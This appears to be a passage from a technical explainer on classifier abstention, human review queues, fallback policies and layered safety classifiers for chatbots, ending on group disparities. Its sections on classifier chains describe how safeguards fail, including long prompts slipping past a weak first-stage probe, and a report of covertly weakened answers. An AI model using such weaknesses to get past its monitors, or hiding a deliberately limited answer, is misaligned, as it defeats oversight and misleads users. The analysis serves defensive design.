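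Treating all controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode) solves the policy problem but doesn't supply the missing conversation. The training method also doesn't separate policy cases from those with missing conversation, because models that lean towards opposite labels can produce different labels in both.

The Qwen Team trained the 4-billion-parameter guard with and without the third label and compared F1 scores on 14 benchmarks. The better of the three-label guard's two modes, strict and loose, beat the two-label guard on nine benchmarks, tied on two and lost on three. The largest gains were on two collections of prompts with permissive standards. In loose mode, the score rose from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat and from 70.2 to 80.2 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Strict mode scored 66.2 and 67.9 on these, lower than the two-label guard.

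The label therefore helps only if the operator chooses the right mode. The report's headline averages use the better mode for each benchmark. For the largest model, this gives 90.0 on English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competing guard in the comparison. With one mode throughout, the average falls to 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), below PolyGuard's. An operator with a single clear policy can choose a mode by testing both on its own labelled examples. A service with several policies would need a separate setting for each. In either case, someone would still need to look at the conversation around content that lacks context.

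## Sending doubtful content to human moderators

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, divide the handling of a new post into three decisions: whether to keep it online or remove it, whether to add it to a review queue, and which queued post to review next when a moderator is free. A doubtful post stays visible or hidden, according to the system's original decision, until a moderator reviews it. A moderator who disagrees with that decision reverses it.

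Most posts never reach a moderator. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from Facebook for spring 2023, when the site had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. If each reviewer could judge 10,000 posts a month, together they would see one post in 400.

### Choosing which posts come first

Under Chow's rule, a classifier sends a post to review whenever the loss assigned to a review is lower than the expected loss from the best guess, regardless of how many posts qualify. Suppose 900 posts a day qualify and the moderators can handle 300. The operator then has to rank the 900 by how much expected loss a review would prevent and send the top 300. The threshold becomes the expected loss prevented by reviewing the 300th post, so it changes with the day's traffic.

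How much harm a review prevents depends on the post's severity and reach as well as the classifier's doubt. Lykouris and Weng multiply a post's harm per view by its number of views in each period, then add up the results for as long as the post remains visible. The table applies this idea to three invented posts. The last column shows the expected loss without a review, assuming the system chooses whichever of its two guesses has the lower expected loss.

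| Post | Probability of harm | Loss per 1,000 views if missed | Loss per 1,000 views if wrongly removed | Views still to come | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible insult, quiet thread | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Possible insult, popular thread | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Possible threat | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 10 |

Moderators should review the insult in the popular thread first and the insult in the quiet thread last, even though the classifier's prediction is least certain for that last post. If the popular insult is a video that takes three times as long to review as the other posts, the threat should come first, because a minute spent on it prevents more loss. Only future views count towards expected loss, so if the popular post waits until 19,000 of its 20,000 views have passed, its expected loss drops to 1 and it moves to the end of the queue.

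### Most doubtful or most toxic

An early experiment by Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two simpler ways of ordering the queue, neither of which uses severity or reach. One put the comments with the highest toxicity score $p$ first. The other put the most doubtful comments first, using $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The scores came from versions of the language model BERT trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where 9.6% of comments were toxic. The test data were other Wikipedia comments and a million comments from news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. Simulated moderators reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and never made a mistake.

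The researchers measured review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. With perfect moderators, it determines the accuracy of the whole system:

$$\text{system accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of comments reviewed. The standard BERT model was right on 96.3% of the news comments. If moderators reviewed 2% of them and the model was wrong about half of those, the system would be right on 97.3%.

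Kivlichan and colleagues report that reviewing the most doubtful comments first increased review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On Wikipedia, changing the review order did more than any change to the model to improve the system's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones.

On news comments, the advantage in review efficiency disappeared as the review budget grew. With standard training, reviewing the comments with the highest toxicity scores first became more efficient once moderators reviewed about 2% of the comments. False alarms probably explain this. The model was wrong about 3.7% of news comments, but only 2.5% were toxic, so false alarms made up at least 1.2 of the 3.7 percentage points. Moderators who start with the highest scores see these false alarms early. They reach missed toxic comments late, because those have low scores, so this ordering does little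 for an operator who cares mainly about misses.

Review efficiency also has to fall as the budget grows. If the model is wrong about 3.7% of comments and moderators review 20%, at most 19% of the reviews can correct an error. Efficiency figures are therefore comparable only at the same budget.

### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, replaced the simple doubt score with a second model trained to predict whether the first one is right. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a content moderation company. The first model, a general language model, answers whether a post falls into a prohibited category with one of four codes:

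- 0 for no
- 1 for yes
- 2 for inconclusive evidence, such as a missing transcript or an unclear picture
- 3 for an inconclusive definition, where the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself

Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases that a model codes as missing evidence to senior reviewers, and using those it codes as policy gaps to revise the guidelines. The models used these two codes on fewer than 5% of cases, and the study doesn't test whether they chose the right code.

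The second model is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of signals with a penalty on large weights. It estimates the probability that the first model's answer is correct, using three groups of signals: the probabilities the first model gave the possible codes, the confidence it stated, and whether it answered 2 or 3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. Removing any of the three groups generally made the system more expensive. The researchers also tried having the first model reason before answering, but this made it more confident and less well calibrated, so they left it out of their results.

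They tested the system on two collections. One is OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 English texts, which they split into separate judgements for each category of harm. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence and death, drugs and alcohol, and content for children. The test sets had about 900 text judgements and 300 videos. The researchers fixed the number of wrong answers at 150 for text and 45 for video, so the dollar figures don't describe ordinary traffic.

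On text, the second model reduced the reported cost for all seven language models tested, by 29% to 71% compared with the best simple confidence score. For GPT-4o-mini, the cost fell from $132 to $38, and the number of cases sent to people fell from 331 to 148. On video, the cost was lower for six of nine language models, the same for two and slightly higher for one. For two of the nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, accepting every answer would have been cheaper than using the second model.

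### How the cost formula changes the savings

The reported savings depend on an unusual cost formula. Let $L$ be the cost of an error and $R$ the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues calculate

$$C = L \times \text{errors accepted} + (R - L) \times \text{errors caught} + R \times \text{correct answers reviewed}.$$

The paper describes this as the cost relative to accepting every answer. By that measure, a caught error should earn a credit of $L$, and an accepted error should add no penalty, because the baseline accepts it too. But the formula also subtracts $L$ for each accepted error, so catching an error instead of accepting it improves the total by $2L - R$, when the real improvement is $L - R$.

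This affects which cases seem worth escalating. If an answer has a probability $s$ of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of $L(1-s)$ under the formula, and escalating it costs $R - L(1-s)$. Escalation is cheaper when

$$s < 1 - \frac{R}{2L}.$$

The study assumes that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, which puts the threshold at 0.68. With the plain total cost, accepting still costs $L(1-s)$ but escalating costs $R$, so the threshold is $1 - R/L$, or 0.36. Both thresholds are calculated from the formula, and the paper reports neither. The researchers chose their actual threshold by searching values from 0.35 to 0.70 and found the best value was usually near 0.5.

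When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, reviewing a group of answers saves money only if more than 64% of them are wrong. The published costs for GPT-4o-mini on text imply that about 100 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong, a review efficiency of 68%. The plain total cost was therefore about $122, compared with $127 for accepting every answer. Escalation saved about 4%, far less than one would infer from comparing $38 with $127. For the other six language models, the same calculation gives totals between $128 and $164, so escalation at the chosen thresholds saved nothing.

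The second model is still much better than the simple score at finding errors. The best simple score for GPT-4o-mini was the gap between the two most probable codes. With that score, only about 103 of 331 escalated answers were wrong, and the plain total was about $219. The cost ratio also makes review look unusually expensive. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, escalating with the second model would reduce the total by 57% compared with accepting everything, while escalating with the simple score would reduce it by 47%.

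Bachar and colleagues say that changing the ratio doesn't affect their conclusions, but the results of their published check are inconsistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the check gives costs of 78, 38 and 178 at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9. For a fixed set of escalations, the cost changes linearly with the ratio, so it can't be lowest at the middle ratio. The recalculated totals are approximate because the published numbers don't entirely agree with one another.

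### Learning to defer

These calculations assume reviewers are always right, and the earlier example of fallible reviewers assumed the same error rates on every post. Learning to defer allows their accuracy to vary from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proved that if all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best system hands over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it.

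Suppose a classifier is 70% sure about a post in local slang and 60% sure about a post from a private quarrel. Moderators who know the slang judge 95% of such posts correctly, but they know no more about the quarrel than the classifier does and are right only 55% of the time on posts like that. Mozannar and Sontag's rule sends them the slang post and lets the classifier decide the other, whereas a confidence threshold would send them the quarrel post first. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version with a fixed penalty for consulting the expert, which works like the penalty for handing over in Shaikh's rule.

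To learn the rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct label and the moderator's decision. Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier an extra output, "defer". Training rewards a high probability on the correct label and, in cases the moderator got right, also on "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, each label's output becomes proportional to the probability that the label is correct, and the "defer" output becomes proportional to the moderator's chance of being right. For the slang post, these probabilities are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.95. Dividing each by their sum gives outputs of 36%, 15% and 49%, so the system defers because "defer" has the highest output.

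Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also improve the division of labour. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. The classifier fits neither group well if it is trained alone on all the cases, but if it can defer, it leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one. However, such a classifier may perform poorly on the posts it defers, which is a problem when moderators are too busy to review them.

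The correct labels must come from somewhere other than the moderator. Many platforms treat a moderator's decision as the correct label, but a system trained on such data would learn to always defer, because the moderator would never be marked wrong. A panel of experienced reviewers could independently judge a sample of cases, but this is expensive, and a single moderator sees only a small part of the traffic. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists more recent research on several experts, missing expert decisions and control over how much work each expert gets.

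### Delays and congestion

Standard learning to defer also assumes that the expert answers immediately. Suppose 100 doubtful posts arrive every hour and moderators can review 80. After ten hours, 200 posts are waiting, and a post joining the queue will wait two and a half hours. If it gets half its views in that time, the review can prevent at most half the harm. Every post added to the queue also delays the ones behind it, and a fixed penalty per review doesn't account for that delay.

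Lykouris and Weng built this delay into the decision to send a post for review. Their algorithm, BACID, sorts posts into types and admits a new one to the queue if

$$\beta \, r \, \ell \ge Q.$$

Here $r$ is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, $\ell$ is the number of periods it will stay visible, $Q$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the weight given to prevented harm. Suppose $r$ is 2 per hour, the post will be visible for 24 hours and $\beta$ is 0.25. BACID then admits the post for review if no more than 12 posts of its type are waiting. The more posts are waiting, the greater the expected harm must be for a new one to be admitted. For the next review, BACID picks the type with the most posts waiting, giving more weight to types that are quick to review.

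Fixed thresholds on a post's average harmfulness, which Lykouris and Weng describe as the usual practice, can't adjust in this way. They also don't account for how much posts of the same type differ. If every post of one type is very slightly harmful, the type is close to the threshold, but a moderator would learn nothing by reviewing a post. In another type, one post in ten does 20 units of harm and the other nine do 5 units of good each. These posts are beneficial on average and far from the threshold, yet leaving one up without review has an expected loss of 2 units.

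Lykouris and Weng compared policies by how much their average loss exceeded that of an idealized system with the same review capacity. If a policy relies on the classifier alone or sends everything to people, this excess loss can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays visible. With BACID, it grows only with the square root of that time, and they proved that no deterministic policy can achieve slower growth. They assume that reviewers are always right and that a post gets the same number of views in every period. Real posts often get most of their views early, which makes delay more harmful than it is in the model.

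The queue also determines what the classifier learns, because only reviewed posts get new labels. Suppose users invent a coded insult and the classifier clears it with high confidence. No moderator sees it, so no label corrects the classifier. The malware detector DRMD had a similar problem when its abstentions were its only source of new labels.

A common remedy is to estimate the value of reviewing unfamiliar types optimistically, so that more of them enter the queue. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it counts the benefit of deciding the current post correctly but ignores the label's value for later posts. The learning version of their algorithm adds a priority queue. If it's still unclear whether a type of post is harmful on average, the algorithm puts an example in this queue to be reviewed first. The priority queue holds only one post at a time, so learning can't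 use up the review budget.

### What reviewers do with deferred cases

Reviewers may be much less accurate on deferred cases than on ordinary ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, some of which showed an animal. On a balanced set of photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the AI model 97.2%. The researchers had the model defer on the most doubtful 1% and showed 198 people recruited online 80 of those photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half.

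Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions.

| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |

The other two conditions showed the model's prediction, with or without the notice that it had deferred. On average, participants were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't, and wrong predictions caused the difference. On photographs the model had misclassified, accuracy was 41.9% when participants saw only its prediction, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice of deferral helped because it signalled that the photograph was difficult, which made people concentrate.

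People and the model found the same photographs hard, which is a more serious worry for abstention. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs. These figures imply an expected human accuracy of about 60%, so handing over the hardest 1% would have raised accuracy by roughly two percentage points on those photographs and by almost nothing overall. Professional moderators may do better than people recruited online, particularly if they can see context that the classifier lacks.

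By contrast, the clinicians in the survey by Jabbour and colleagues missed more needed treatments when the AI tool deferred, possibly because the predictions it showed drew attention away from those it withheld. Each patient could have several conditions, and the tool withheld its prediction for some while showing it for others. Moderation tools often also give separate scores for hate, violence, sexual content and other categories. A moderator who sees "hate: no, sexual content: no, violence: undetermined" might read the last entry as another "no".

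Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools in practice, the miss rate was 2 percentage points higher when the tool deferred, compared with 13 points among the other 181. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the researchers didn't test the difference for statistical significance.

A moderation team can measure these effects by adding posts with known answers to the queue and varying what moderators see. The experiments suggest hiding the classifier's verdict at first, at least on doubtful posts. It is less clear whether to tell moderators that the classifier abstained, since telling them helped in one study and increased misses in the other.

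### Evaluating the classifier and reviewers together

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an AI agent and its human reviewers as one system. The operator sets a reliability target, and the procedure uses one set of cases to look for the cheapest review policy that meets it, then tests that policy unchanged on new cases. This avoids the weakness in the study by Faulkner and colleagues, who chose their thresholds on the test data.

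Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, applied the method to 16 AI systems that audited 750 cases from patient records. The systems could answer yes, no, or "indeterminate", either because data were missing or because the case was medically ambiguous. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. An operator who chose by accuracy alone would pick GPT-5.4 and need about a third more reviews than with Sonnet 5.

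The review rates are higher than the accuracy figures alone would require. Perfect reviewers could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.8% to 76% by checking 12% of cases chosen at random. Part of the difference probably comes from the statistical test's safety margin. These results are for medical audits, but the same procedure would work for moderation, where the target could be a limit on views of harmful content instead of overall accuracy.

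### Platform practice and the law on complaints

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would need much higher confidence before removing content, and that it would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. It had also begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before enforcing its rules. Meta thus raised the upper threshold of the abstention band, but many posts below it stay online unless someone reports them, rather than going to moderators.

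The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement when users appeal a moderation decision. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small companies must accept appeals for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how appeals are decided, and a platform may not decide them solely by automated means. The article doesn't require a person to take part in the original decision, so a classifier may still remove a post automatically.

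Complaints can bring a classifier's confident mistakes to a moderator's attention, which abstention can't do. The author of a wrongly removed post can object, but a harmful post that the classifier confidently allowed reaches a moderator only if another user reports it. Complaints also take time to review, so a platform that removes more posts automatically to reduce reviews may have to do some of those reviews later.

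## Fallbacks when no human can decide in time

A chatbot usually starts its reply within seconds, before a moderator could read the request. Someone who downloads a program is waiting to open it, and a comment on a live broadcast may lose most of its audience before it reaches the front of a review queue. The system therefore has to do something with each undecided item before a person has judged it. If the programmers haven't specified a fallback, the code will still let the item through or stop it by default, whether or not they intended that result.

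| Fallback | Cost if the item is harmless | Cost if the item is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it | The user waits | None until someone decides |
| Allow it with limits | The user gets less than they asked for | Some of the harm |
| Allow it and review later | None | All the harm done before the review |
| Collect more evidence | Delay and extra work | Little, if the system holds the item meanwhile |
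| Ask a stronger model | A short delay and more computing | All of it, if the stronger model is also wrong |
| Apply a protective default | The user loses some functions until they correct the error | Whatever the default doesn't prevent |

A system can hold an item, as quarantine does with files, or collect more evidence, as the systems that investigated security alerts did by searching the logs again. It can also allow the item and review it later, but this only suits harm that someone can undo or cut short. A platform can remove a post after an hour, but an AI company can't take back instructions that its chatbot has already given. More evidence or a stronger model may still leave the case undecided, so a system that relies on them needs another fallback.

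### Fail open and fail closed

A system fails open if it lets undecided items through and fails closed if it blocks them. The terms also apply to equipment that loses power, such as an electric lock, which fails open if it releases and fails closed if it stays locked.

Let $q$ be the share of undecided items that are harmful, and let $M$ and $F$ again be the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Failing open costs $qM$ per item and failing closed costs $(1-q)F$, so failing closed is cheaper when

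$$q > \frac{F}{M+F}.$$

This limit is the same as for a classifier that must always answer, about 9% with the earlier illustrative penalties of 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm. The right fallback can differ between a test and real traffic. Classifier A in the scoring example should have failed closed in its balanced test, where about half of its undecided posts were harmful, but failed open in realistic traffic, where only about 1% were.

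If the system has a trustworthy probability for each undecided item, it can block those above 9% and clear the rest. If it has no such probability, for example after a timeout, a single rule for all undecided items makes more sense.

If a person will eventually review the item, an error lasts only until then. Let $D$ be the cost of delaying a harmless item, and $s$ the share of a harmful item's damage that happens before the review. Assuming the reviewer is always right, holding the item is cheaper than allowing it when

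$$q > \frac{D}{D+sM}.$$

Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm. A harmful post that would get a tenth of its views before review has $s = 0.1$, so the platform should hold posts like it only if more than about 9% are harmful. Ransomware can do all its damage as soon as someone opens it, so $s = 1$ and the threshold for holding a file is about 1%.

### Limited answers

A limited answer can be cheaper than either allowing or blocking a request. Suppose it does a share $a$ of the harm that a full answer would do, and costs a harmless user a share $b$ of what a refusal would cost. Its expected cost is

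$$qaM + (1-q)bF.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the expected loss from a limited answer is $2 + 8q$, which is lower than the loss from either allowing or blocking when $q$ is between about 2% and 44%. Such a range exists exactly when $a + b$ is less than 1, because at the point where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss, a limited answer has $a + b$ times that loss. A vague answer would fail this test if it frustrated honest users almost as much as a refusal and still gave malicious users much of what they wanted.

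According to Anthropic's help pages, when its safety checks block a request to Claude Fable, the request may go to a weaker Opus model in the same conversation, with a notice to the user. Opus 5 currently handles blocked requests about biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 handles those about offensive cybersecurity techniques. Opus 5 has a similar fallback, but users can turn off automatic switching. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or sends it to a less capable model.

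An imprecise classifier is easier to tolerate when the fallback causes little disruption. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier and refined it later, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model's general release.

Users also need to know that they have received a limited answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic at first covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for some AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers and developers objected. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's announcement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. A hidden limit is worse for a harmless user than a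 visible one, because a researcher may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best attempt and waste days on it.

### Chains of classifiers

Asking a stronger model is often affordable because only a few cases need it. A chain, or cascade, of two classifiers works as follows:

1. A cheap model scores every item.
2. If the score is clear enough, the system acts on it.
3. Otherwise, the item goes to an expensive model, which decides alone or in combination with the first score.
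4. If the case is still undecided, the system applies one of the other fallbacks.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per item, the expensive one costs 50, and the system escalates 3% of items. The average cost is

$$1 + 0.03 \times 50 = 2.5$$

units, compared with 50 for running the expensive model on everything. At an escalation rate of 10%, the average would be 6 units.

A chain can also reduce false alarms, because the expensive model can clear harmless items that the cheap model escalates. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for escalation without blocking many more users.

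The expensive model can't catch harmful requests that the cheap model confidently clears, because it never receives them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The cheap model escalates 300 requests, including 90 harmful ones, and confidently clears the rest, including the other 10 harmful ones. If the expensive model catches 81 of the 90, the chain misses 19. Even a perfect expensive model would leave 10 misses. To get below 10, the operator has to improve the cheap model or escalate more requests.

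As in content moderation, measuring these misses requires sampling the cleared requests. Sending a random 1% of the 9,700 to the expensive model would add about half a unit to the average cost, but the sample would usually contain none of the ten misses.

### Anthropic's classifier chains

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two chains of classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both chains judge each answer together with the user's request while Claude is still writing it.

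The earlier chain used two language models. The smaller one needed about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Because the smaller model ran on all traffic, it used about 77% of the chain's compute, so making that stage more efficient would probably have saved the most. The chain needed 5.4 times less compute than a single classifier from an earlier stage of the project, but a factor of 3 came from updating the classifier, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the chain.

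The later chain, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations and adds almost no computation. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

In a month-long trial on real traffic that began on December 1, 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the added computing raised the cost of running Claude by about 1%, compared with about 23% for the system the company had published a year earlier.

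| System | Computing (first system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Chain of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Chain of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates include correct refusals, so the probe chain raised false alarms on at most 5 in 10,000 exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the improvement from the 0.38% that the company reported in 2025. In their own comparison, however, the probe chain refused slightly more traffic than the single classifier, and its clear advantage was that it used less compute.

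The probe chain may also catch more, but this is less certain. People hired to get past the safeguards found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier and one in 198,000 attempts against the probe chain. Those counts are too small to show a difference.

If the probe's score stays below the threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier. But the probe keeps scoring as Claude writes, so an exchange that looks harmless at first can still trigger escalation later. Giving the first stage an easier task can also limit confident misses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI system whose first stage only checks whether the content concerns biology. Such a filter should miss fewer dangerous requests than one that has to detect danger, but it also escalates ordinary biology homework.

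### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies two thresholds to a probe's score to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears requests with very low scores and flags those with very high scores. Gemini, prompted to act as a classifier, decides the rest. If the probe gives a harmless request a very high score, the request is flagged without Gemini checking it, whereas Anthropic's system never refuses an exchange before its second classifier has scored it.

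The table compares the probe that the researchers selected for further tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each working alone.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short harmful prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses in longer conversations | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.6% | 2.0% |

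The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. When it passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the chain had a lower weighted error than either model alone, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Kramár and colleagues also report that a chain can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to process, passing on 8% of them would reduce the cost only to about a twelfth of Flash's, so the two figures probably describe different threshold settings.

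The weighted error mostly measures false alarms on ordinary traffic, because the researchers gave the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, each miss still counts about 100 times as much as each false alarm. But a lower weighted error need not come from fewer misses. The paper's introduction says the chain has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, yet the graph it cites shows the weighted error.

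Tests with very long prompts show how a poor first stage could undermine a chain. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short harmful prompts and 99% of very long ones. If it gave those long prompts very low scores, a chain would clear them without passing them to Gemini. The selected probe, which scores a prompt by its most suspicious short stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt, missed only 3% of the long ones. Google has since used this research to deploy probes in Gemini.

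### Age prediction as a protective default

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours of use and the user's stated age. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults the whole account to "a safer experience".

That experience reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The account stays active. In August, OpenAI added break reminders and prompts that steer users from quick homework answers towards step-by-step teaching (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). These additions make the default somewhat more annoying for an adult who receives it by mistake.

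An adult who has been wrongly restricted can correct the mistake through Persona, an identity-checking company. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images, and stops predicting the user's age after verification. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a quick way to restore access. The help page limits that promise to adults who lost the adult version because of an updated prediction. Others have to check whether verification is available for their account.

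If adults can easily reverse a wrong restriction, a service can justify defaulting to the teen version for more users. Suppose leaving a minor in the adult version does 100 units of harm and leaving an adult in the teen version does 10. The default is then worthwhile if the user has more than a 9% chance of being a minor. If 80% of wrongly restricted adults verify their age, and each of them suffers only 1 unit of harm, the average harm from a false alarm falls to 2.8 units and the threshold falls to about 3%.

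Mistaking a minor for an adult is less likely to get corrected than the reverse, because a 14-year-old with the adult version has little reason to complain. Parents have limited power to help. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, even if a linked parent learns that a child's protections are about to end by mistake, only the child can verify their age.

Reports describe both kinds of error. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age-detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 a week, so that rate would affect about 12 million if it applied to all of them. After the launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version, some of them paying subscribers,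 but gave no error rate. With roughly 900 million adult users a week, wrongly restricting even 1% would affect 9 million people.

In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts with signs of a young user (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). OpenAI disputed the wider assessment, objecting that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That objection doesn't address age prediction. The article also says that Common Sense Media receives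 money from OpenAI.

The test doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, whose hours and habits may differ from the testers'. But its results are hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting users whenever information is incomplete, unless the system treats a stated adult age as nearly decisive. A default for doubtful cases also doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* gives the example of a family computer, where the system may apply an adult's profile to a child who uses the same account.

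OpenAI defends the default by arguing that minors need significant protection from a new and powerful technology. Its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and acknowledges that ID checks compromise adults' privacy. The strength of this argument depends partly on what the adult version allows. In March, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its plan to add erotic text chats for adults. If it introduces them, minors mistaken for adults will have access to more harmful material, and the company should apply the default at a lower probability that the user is a minor.

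The privacy objection is that OpenAI infers age from people's habits and then asks those it gets wrong for a selfie or an ID. One user quoted by TechRadar threatened to delete their account if asked for a selfie. Persona's deletion policy reduces the risk of a leak, but users still have to trust another company with their face or documents. Another objection is that adults who can't or won't verify their age may lose access to legitimate uses, such as writing violent fiction, for as long as the prediction stays wrong.

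## Who bears the cost of abstention and who can exploit it

Abstention can lower a classifier's average error rate while barely reducing its errors on one group of people. Suppose a content moderation classifier judges 1,000 general posts and 100 posts that mention a particular religion, and abstains on the fifth of each group it is least confident about.

| Posts | Errors before | Errors withheld | Errors among verdicts given |
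|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general | 50 (5.0%) | 42 | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| 100 mentioning the religion | 20 (20.0%) | 4 | 16 of 80 (20.0%) |
| All 1,100 | 70 (6.4%) | 46 | 24 of 880 (2.7%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the error rate on posts about the religion does not fall. If the classifier treats the religion's name as evidence of harm, it makes those errors with high confidence, so a confidence threshold does not catch them. If only two of the 20 withheld verdicts had been errors, the error rate on the rest would have risen to 22.5%.

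If reviewers judge every withheld post correctly, review eliminates 84% of the errors on general posts but only 20% of the errors on posts about the religion.

### Confident errors on one group

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, including toxic comments. They chose tasks in which models learn a misleading shortcut. In one, models trained to detect fluid around the lung relied partly on the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. The models therefore did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube, the people most likely to be undiagnosed.

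Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but results varied for the group with the lowest accuracy. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases they answered raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When a model classified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

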